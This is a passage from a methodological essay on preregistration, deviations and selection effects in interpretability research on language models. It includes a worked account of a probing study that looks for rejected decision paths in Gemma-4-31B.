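This list is more useful than a single overall verdict because it shows readers which claims each deviation affects, but it helps only if the main text is consistent with it. The main text gives the effect of the manager's knowledge as 33 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 13 for Qwen 3.6, and both figures come from the restricted cases. The section on the fourth experiment reports effects of 48 and 24 points without mentioning that the experiment was not preregistered. A reader who skips the appendix would take those figures for confirmatory results.

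### When a deviation should cost a claim its status

A change should end a claim's confirmatory status if it could have affected the verdict and the researcher could have known something about the result when making it. The following rules apply this standard to common cases.

| Deviation | Status of the claim |
|---|---|
| The run crashes before anyone sees a result, and the researcher repeats all of it | Confirmatory |
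| The code departed from a clear registered rule, and the researcher corrects it | Confirmatory, with both results reported |
| The researcher withdraws a prediction before the test | No verdict on that prediction; the others are unaffected |
| A record required by the plan is missing | Confirmatory only if another dated record establishes the same fact |
| A gate or positive control fails | Unscorable |
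| The researcher changes a layer, measure, threshold or exclusion after seeing results | The registered version remains confirmatory, and the new one is exploratory |
| The researcher revises the instrument after a failed run | The first run becomes a pilot, and the second needs a new plan and fresh data |
| The researcher settles the analysis during data collection | Exploratory, unless records show that nobody had seen the outcomes |

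Under these rules, the fourth harness study could have kept its confirmatory status if a dated copy of the code and data had fixed the same prompts. When a change makes a test exploratory, every claim that depends on the change should be labeled exploratory too. If a researcher excludes some prompts after seeing the results, every result computed on the remaining prompts is exploratory, but a result from another dataset is unaffected.

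Researchers should put such a table in the plan. Otherwise they will have to judge each deviation when they already know which judgement would save the result.

### What to report about the pilot

The final paper should repeat the pilot history from the plan, along with the details of any null result. To let readers judge how far the result extends, it should also give:

- each pair's score on the competence gate;
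- the date of the selection criteria, and whether any of them used the predicted effect;
- the size of the effect in every pair where the researcher looked for it;
- the number of probes, layers and doses tried;
- the number of test items that each exclusion rule removed.

Li and Li disclose that they used pilot data to choose the type of error, the dose and the way of computing the vector. They also name two other types of error that passed their earlier checks and explain why they left them out. They excluded one for a neutral reason: the dataset contained no correct decisions of the relevant kind, so the test for damage to correct decisions could not have failed.

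Li and Li rejected the other type of error because of its pilot effect. They had tried two methods, adding a vector to the model's internal state and adjusting its output scores, and on the pilot data these ranked in the opposite order for this type of error. Leaving it out could have favoured one method, so Li and Li state that the sealed test does not support a general ranking of the two. In the test on Qwen3-8B, adding the vector corrected 38 errors and adjusting the scores corrected 37. Without the disclosure, readers could not have known that the comparison covered a selected case.

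They also report the models that did not work. In Mistral-7B, the chosen vector produced a net gain of 12 correct decisions, while random vectors averaged 29. They did not test the intervention in Qwen3.5-9B, because the plan required 30 correct reference cases and the model had 29. Li and Li later redivided the data in 30 different ways, and the model would have qualified in 57% of them. Its rejection is therefore almost no evidence about whether the intervention would work in Qwen3.5-9B.

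Exclusions can narrow a claim as much as the choice of model. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, the steering test left out errors whose lead peaked in the first few layers, because they were thought to have no late decision to change. This removed 48 of Qwen's 73 wrong minus signs on the determinant test, so the flip rate of 24% describes only the other 25. The researchers found elsewhere that Qwen's early peaks were artefacts and that the model settled those signs late. The exclusion followed the plan and did not depend on the outcome, but its stated reason does not hold for Qwen.

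### Questions for the reader of a finished study

Readers usually meet a study through its abstract, where selection is easiest to miss. Here is an invented example:

> We show that large language models compute intermediate results before final answers. In Model B, probes detect the intermediate result at an earlier layer than the answer in 81% of 400 held-out two-step problems. Replacing the intermediate result changes the answer in 34% of cases, compared with 2% for a random change. We preregistered our analysis after pilot experiments, and the results confirmed all our predictions.

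Seven questions, in this order, expose most of what the abstract leaves out.

1. How many model–task pairs did the researchers test, and how many does the claim cover? They tested one model on one kind of problem, but the first sentence is about large language models in general.
2. How many pairs did they try? "Pilot experiments" could mean one pair or thirty.
3. Do they show the rejected pairs and the reasons? If the other models could not solve the problems, the claim may still hold for models that can. If the others solved them without showing the predicted order, they are evidence against the general claim.
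4. When did the researchers write the selection criteria, and who can confirm the date? The abstract mentions only a preregistered analysis. They may have chosen Model B before registering anything, because the order was clearest there.
5. What was new in the test? "Held-out problems" may be the pilot's templates with different numbers.
6. Which result would have counted as a failure? As in the sample plan, a probe might find the simpler value first whatever the model computes, so the figure of 81% needs a comparison with decoys.
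7. Does the paper report every registered prediction and every deviation? The reader has to compare it with the plan, including the bars, because "all predictions were confirmed" may refer to very lenient ones.

Readers should be able to answer the first three questions from the paper itself, but they may need the registered plan or the code for the others. If a paper does not state how many pairs the researchers tried, the reader should treat the reported pair as selected for its effect, though the result may still be true of that pair.

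Suppose the appendix of the invented study shows that the researchers tried 12 model–task pairs. Three failed the competence gate, eight showed no clear order, and only Model B's pair showed a clear one. The researchers then registered the plan, with a bar of 60% and a suitable comparison, before generating 400 problems from new templates. The result for Model B would then be sound, and an accurate first sentence would read: "In one of nine competent model–task pairs, chosen because it showed the effect in a pilot, the intermediate result appears before the final answer." The finding applies to one pair, and the other eight suggest that the order is uncommon, unless the pilot was too weak to detect it.

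### How far a result from one pair extends

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* applied the same kind of intervention to ten model–task pairs, so its results show what a study of any single pair would have missed. The table gives the share of the test cases' wrong minus signs that flipped at the highest registered dose.

| Model | Determinants | Integrals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
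| Mistral-Small-24B | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |

A researcher who had studied only Llama on integrals would have reported an almost complete success, and one who had studied only Phi would have reported a failure, but neither conclusion would have held across all the models and tasks.

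In all ten pairs, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in at least 70% of the errors that had a clear lead. This timing is common to these models, while the response to steering is not, and a study of only one pair could not have shown that difference.

The same layer can behave differently on different tasks. When Gemma wrongly wrote a plus, layer 58 pushed towards minus by 0.98 logits on determinants but towards plus by 0.66 logits on integrals. A statement such as "layer 58 pushes towards minus" therefore has to name the task.

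Five models are still few. Averaging each model's two flip rates gives a mean of 40% across the five, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Even if the five were a random sample, which they were not, a rough 95% prediction interval for a sixth model would cover the whole range from 0 to 100%.

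## A trajectory study followed from screening to closure

When a language model chooses option A over option B, its answer does not show whether it worked out where B would have led. In *Before the Choice*, a preprint dated November 2026, Sion tested whether the model's internal state just before the answer contains the path it is about to reject. The question comes from neuroscience, where Johnson and Redish found in 2007 that brain activity in rats at decision points represented places ahead of the animal, sometimes along one route and then along another.

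The claim that a language model does something similar is a trajectory interpretation, and Sion planned to test it in steps. The first step was to find one stage of the rejected path in one internal state. Sion would test whether the stages could be read in order only if the first step worked. It failed, but the preprint documents the study's decisions well enough to judge each one.

Earlier work gave some reason to expect success. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through graphs that contained two correct routes and a decoy. When a model wrote one correct route, its states from reading the prompt held 1.5 to 7.6 times as much information about the other correct route as about the decoy. However, the unused route was also correct, so the task did not require the model to reject it. A model that marks every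 node on a route to the goal could produce the same ratio without comparing routes.

### The task and the first target

Each problem, which Sion calls a world, is a small graph written out as rules. Here is an invented example:

> Choosing A leads to K, and choosing B leads to R. K leads to M, M to P, and P to Y, which is worth 9 points. R leads to S, S to V, and V to Z, which is worth 2 points.

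The real worlds use arbitrary labels, and the model may answer only A or B. The right answer here is A, so the rejected path is R, S, V, Z.

The first target was the end of the rejected path, Z in the example. Before recording any internal states, Sion checked 300 pilot worlds and found that the target always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A program could find it by comparing the printed rewards, so a probe that read it would have shown nothing about paths. Sion replaced it with the second state on the rejected path, S in the example.

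This check used only the text, so it could not favour the hypothesis, and it prevented a shortcut from producing a result that would have looked like a discovery. It did not remove every shortcut. A program can still start at the lowest reward and follow the rules backwards from Z to V to S, so a successful probe would not show whether the model had looked ahead from B or worked backwards from the reward.

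### Screening four models

The first model, Qwen3-4B, chose correctly in 9 of 16 two-step worlds (56%), below the registered threshold of 70%, so Sion dropped it. A 16-item test is imprecise, but a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score this low only about 3% of the time, and Qwen3-4B also scored close to chance on longer paths.

A new screening protocol then compared three models with about 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B failed with 61% and OLMo-3.1-32B failed with 55%. Gemma-4-31B got 40 out of 40. It then passed a separate check on 1,320 new worlds, with 60 out of 60 on two-step paths and 48 out of 60 on the four-step paths that the main test would use.

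This was a sound way to choose a model. Accuracy is a neutral criterion, the gaps were too large to be due to chance, and the second check gave an estimate of Gemma's accuracy that was not inflated by selection. A stricter gate would have used four-step worlds from the start, since the main test depended on them.

Even a neutral gate can affect a study's results, because it may select for a method as well as for skill. If Gemma succeeds where the others fail because it works backwards from the largest reward, researchers would be looking for the rejected path in a model that never needs to follow it.

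### A poor result on the development data

Sion generated two sets of 4,800 worlds, one for development and one for the sealed test, with no labels or prompts in common. In each world, the probe received the state *z* at the last token before Gemma's answer and scored every candidate label *c* by the formula

*s*(*c* | *z*) = *z*ᵀ*UV*ᵀ*e*(*c*).

Here *e*(*c*) is Gemma's input embedding of the label, and *U* and *V* are matrices fitted to the development data. The probe's answer is the label with the highest score.

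Each world had six candidates (K, M, P, R, S and V in the example). The probe was scored correct only if it identified the target in both of two related worlds, which independent guesses would achieve once in 36 attempts (0.028). The registered rule also required the probe to beat each of four baselines, with the 95% interval for its lead entirely above zero.

The search covered 136 combinations of layer, probe size and regularization. The best scored 0.030 on 77 pairs of development worlds, which is equivalent to about two pairs. Taking the best of 136 usually inflates a score, so this result is even weaker than it looks. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no internal states, scored 0.156.

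Sion went ahead with the sealed test as planned, arguing that the freeze ruled out changes to the layer or the probe. Leaving the passing criterion alone was right, but Sion could still have changed the probe because nobody had opened the sealed data. Development data is meant to show when an instrument needs work. Sion could have fitted a new probe on that data and recorded the change in a dated amendment, and the test would still have been confirmatory. The existing probe had almost no chance of passing, because its score would have had to rise from 0.030 to well above the text baseline.

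### The sealed test

The first attempt to record Gemma's states on the test worlds crashed before the model had processed anything, so repeating it did no harm. Sion excluded 1,000 worlds in which Gemma chose wrongly and nine in which its two options tied. The main analysis used 293 pairs from 200 families of related worlds, more than the required 180 pairs and 100 families.

| Method | Pairs solved | Probe's lead (95% interval) |
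|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.020 | |
| Probe given only the average word vector of the prompt | 0.000 | +0.020 (+0.007 to +0.038) |
| Probe trained on shuffled targets | 0.020 | 0.000 (−0.021 to +0.020) |
| Seven text features and the model's choice | 0.195 | −0.174 (−0.220 to −0.129) |
| Probes for four other states, then a guess between the two left | about 0.020 | +0.001 (−0.016 to +0.020) |

The probe beat only the first of the four baselines, so the hypothesis failed its registered test. The text baseline solved almost a fifth of the pairs without tracing any path, which showed that the replacement target still had shortcuts. A comparison with chance alone would not have revealed these shortcuts.

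One registered secondary analysis could not run because the frozen probe could handle only 6 candidates, while the worlds it covered, those with misleading extra rewards, have 7 or 10. A trial run on one invented world of each type would have caught this before the freeze.

### Why the probe failed

Sion accepted the result and looked for its cause on the development data, labelling everything from this stage exploratory. Simple probes could predict Gemma's choice from its states with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00, but the original probe could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt, such as K, the state right after the chosen action. Because the original probe was not a reliable measuring tool, the result provides little evidence about rejected paths.

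The weak point was *e*(*c*), because a vector taken out of context contains nothing about a label's place in the graph. Sion replaced it with Gemma's internal state as it processes the label in the prompt. The new probe identified K about 96% of the time and solved up to about 69% of the target pairs.

The improvement over the earlier score of 0.020 has a simpler explanation than a breakthrough. Only two labels lie at the second step, M on the chosen path and S on the rejected one. The states recorded in context can reveal a label's depth, so a probe that recognises M can find S by elimination. A control that did this solved 0.818 of the pairs, compared with 0.688 for the probe it was tested against.

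The size of the probe's lead depended on the choice of control. A control with the same number of parameters as the probe solved 0.403 of the pairs, while a simpler linear control solved 0.571. A researcher who used only the first control would have seen the probe lead by almost 29 percentage points and could have taken that as evidence that the state before the answer holds the rejected path.

Sion had already written and hashed a plan to test the new probe on fresh worlds, but suspended the plan before generating any. This was probably the best decision in the study, because the test would very likely have succeeded, and more worlds would only have made a misleading result more precise.

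### Whether an instrument check would have saved the test

Before the sealed test, there was already evidence that the probe could not detect the first state. In the example, that state is R, which is printed right beside the rejected action B. On the development data, a probe of the same design identified the first state only 19% of the time, when guessing would give 17%, while the text features identified it every time.

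PCI Registered Reports, a platform that reviews Registered Reports, asks researchers to specify such checks in advance. If the plan had required the probe to identify K in at least 80% of development worlds before anyone opened the test set, the probe would have failed. The hypothesis could not have been scored, and the test set would have stayed unopened.

The saving on data collection would have been small, since recording Gemma's states on all 4,800 test worlds cost 75 cents. The larger benefit would have been a more accurate verdict of "unscorable", because readers could mistake "not met" for a finding about the model when the instrument had not worked.

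But relying on that check alone could have led to a worse error. The repaired probe passes it easily, and the registered baselines would probably not have exposed the elimination problem. The fourth baseline was meant to cover elimination, but it picks at random between the last two labels in each world, so it can solve at most a quarter of the pairs on average. A probe that solves 69% would have outperformed it, and the study might have reported that Gemma represents the path it rejects.

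*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example of a test that an empty answer can pass. A simplified description of a physical system is often required to predict its own future. A description that maps every state to zero does this perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. Sion's study therefore needed to check both that the probe could read a known label and that nothing except the rejected path could reveal the target.

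### A task that rules out elimination

For the next version, Sion gave each path a fork. In the example, R would lead to both S and W. One rule links S to V, which continues to a reward, and another links W to X, which continues to a dead end. In the paired world, the two rules swap starting points, so W leads to V and S leads to X. The target is whichever of S and W leads to the reward. The chosen path and the list of labels stay the same.

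A language model reads from left to right, so its state at one token cannot depend on later text. In the "late" version of the task, the prompt introduces S and W before the two rules that change. Gemma's states at those labels are therefore identical in both worlds, which Sion verified bit for bit in 1,000 pairs. A probe that uses only these states and the model's choice must give the same answer in both worlds, so its accuracy cannot exceed 50%. A probe that scores higher must use the state just before the answer.

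Two corrections came before any recording. In early drafts, a program could find the target by counting how often each label appeared, so Sion lengthened the dead ends. The second correction was to the scoring rule, which gave credit for solving both worlds of a pair and put chance at 25%. A probe that always switches its answer between the two worlds, with no information about which order is right, solves both half of the time. In simulations, such a probe counted as a discovery under this rule every time.

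The corrected rule scores each world separately against 50%. It averages the results within each family and checks how often an average this high would arise if every family's lead over 50% were equally likely to be positive or negative. In simulations without a real effect, this gave false positives 2.2–2.5% of the time, as intended for a 2.5% threshold. The change was legitimate because no results existed yet. Simulating the null beforehand is a good habit for any unusual scoring rule.

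### The positive controls

In the first 2,000 worlds, the probe decoded the target with an accuracy of 0.479. The main positive control tested whether the probe could pick the first state on the chosen path from twelve candidates, and passing required a score of 0.80. The probe scored 0.399 on this control, so Sion declared the result for the target inconclusive.

Part of the problem was the choice of layer. The study had chosen layer 56 because probes read the target best there, but the scores were all close to chance, so the choice was effectively random. At layer 40 the positive control reached 0.752, and it kept rising with more training data. Sion kept the bar at 0.80 even though the control was close to it, added 3,000 worlds, and chose the layer by the positive control alone. The final evaluation used 200 families not used in training or selection.

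| What the probe had to read | Chance | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First state on the chosen path (control) | 0.08 | 0.886 (0.855 to 0.915) |
| Which fork of the chosen path leads to the reward (control) | 0.50 | 0.756 (0.720 to 0.795) |
| Which fork of the rejected path leads to the reward, late version | 0.50 | 0.521 (0.480 to 0.557) |
| The same, early version | 0.50 | 0.703 (0.648 to 0.758) |

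Both controls passed, while the late result was compatible with guessing (p = 0.18). The repair was careful because the researcher never used the target to tune the instrument. But the second control is less like the target than it seems, because it covered all kinds of worlds, including those where the states at the labels differ between the paired worlds and can help the probe. It therefore does not show that the probe would find a fork when only the state before the answer can help.

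In the early version, the prompt gives the decisive rules before it introduces S and W, so Gemma's states at the two labels can already reflect which one leads to the reward. The probe reached 0.703, compared with 0.517 for the best control that did not use the state before the answer. Sion ran this comparison after seeing the result, and trained the controls on a mixture of versions that may not have suited them. Still, the study's closing status, "unchosen continuation not detected", fits only the late version.

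### What the null supports

*Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (Zhang and Yao, 2026), a study of emotional responses to sound, reports a minimum detectable effect with every null result, which is the smallest effect the test would probably have found. For the late version, the published p-value and interval suggest that the test had about an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 0.56. It could easily have missed 0.52 or 0.53.

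The null result therefore shows only that, in the late version, this kind of probe did not detect which fork of the rejected path leads to the reward when applied at layer 40 and the last token of the prompt. Its true accuracy there is unlikely to be much above 0.56. The result is also exploratory, because Sion never ran the redesigned task on a sealed test.

Claiming that the information is absent would require further analysis. PCI Registered Reports recommends Bayesian analyses or equivalence tests, which compare the interval with the smallest effect that would matter. The interval, which extends up to 0.557, would exclude that effect if it were set at ten percentage points above chance, but five points would leave the question open. Even if the effect were excluded, the claim would cover only information that this probe can read.

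The claim is also limited to one model, Gemma. The three models that failed screening are no evidence either way, since nobody looked for the rejected path in them. One model is weak evidence about other competent models, and because Sion picked the four candidates by hand, the single pass does not show how common competent models are. Even for Gemma, the result covers only worlds where it chose correctly, which excludes about 27% of the worlds in the redesigned task.

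### The decision not to run another test

A confirmatory test of the redesigned task would have used about 600 new families. Sion estimated that the test would have a power of about 0.35 if the true accuracy were near 0.52, as in the exploratory data. Sion decided not to run it because such a weak test would probably give a null result, which could be mistaken for a refutation.

A significant result would also have been hard to interpret. With 600 families, accuracy would need to reach roughly 0.526 to be significant, so if the true lead were 2 points, any significant result would overstate it as about 2.6 points or more. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* finds that at a power of 30% or less, significant results are rarely even approximately correct.

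The figure of 0.35 is uncertain because it assumes that the true lead equals the observed lead of 2 points. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* calls pilot studies "next to worthless" for estimating effect sizes. If Sion had instead decided that only a lead of 5 points would matter, the same 600 families would have given power above 90%. A null result would then have been informative and, unlike the existing one, confirmatory.

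Money was not an obstacle to a larger test either. About 2,000 families would have given 80% power to detect a lead of 2 points. Judging by the earlier recordings, this would have cost a few dollars, and the whole study had cost US$4.24. Stopping was still defensible, because a probe that is right 52% of the time would reveal little about how Gemma decides. That is a better reason to stop than low power, which a larger test could have fixed.

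### The chosen and the rejected path

Sion did not set out to test for the study's most interesting result. The probe could read which fork leads to the reward on the chosen path (0.756), but in the late version it could not do so on the rejected path (0.521). This could mean that Gemma keeps information about the path it takes and discards the rest, but the result does not establish it.

A significant result in one test and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the two effects differ. In *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026) examined 200 papers whose titles claimed that an effect depends on sex. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested males and females separately and inferred a sex difference because the effect was significant in only one sex. Sion avoided this mistake by comparing the two paths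 directly in 25 families, where the chosen path led by 26 points (95% interval 12 to 40).

That comparison has other weaknesses. Sion designed the rules to keep the label states identical only for the rejected path. For the chosen path, they happened to be identical in 26 families, which Sion selected after seeing the main results. The two paths also had different rules for which worlds counted, and separate probes. The hypothesis is also post hoc, because it came partly from the first sealed test, where the original probe scored 0.119 on the chosen path and 0.020 on the rejected one.

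Even a real difference would not settle how Gemma decides. A model that works backwards from the largest reward, without looking ahead along either path, would also leave more traces of the chosen one. To test whether the difference is real, Sion calls for a new study with matched pairs, the late order on both paths, equivalent positive controls for each and a fresh sealed test. Sion has not started this study.
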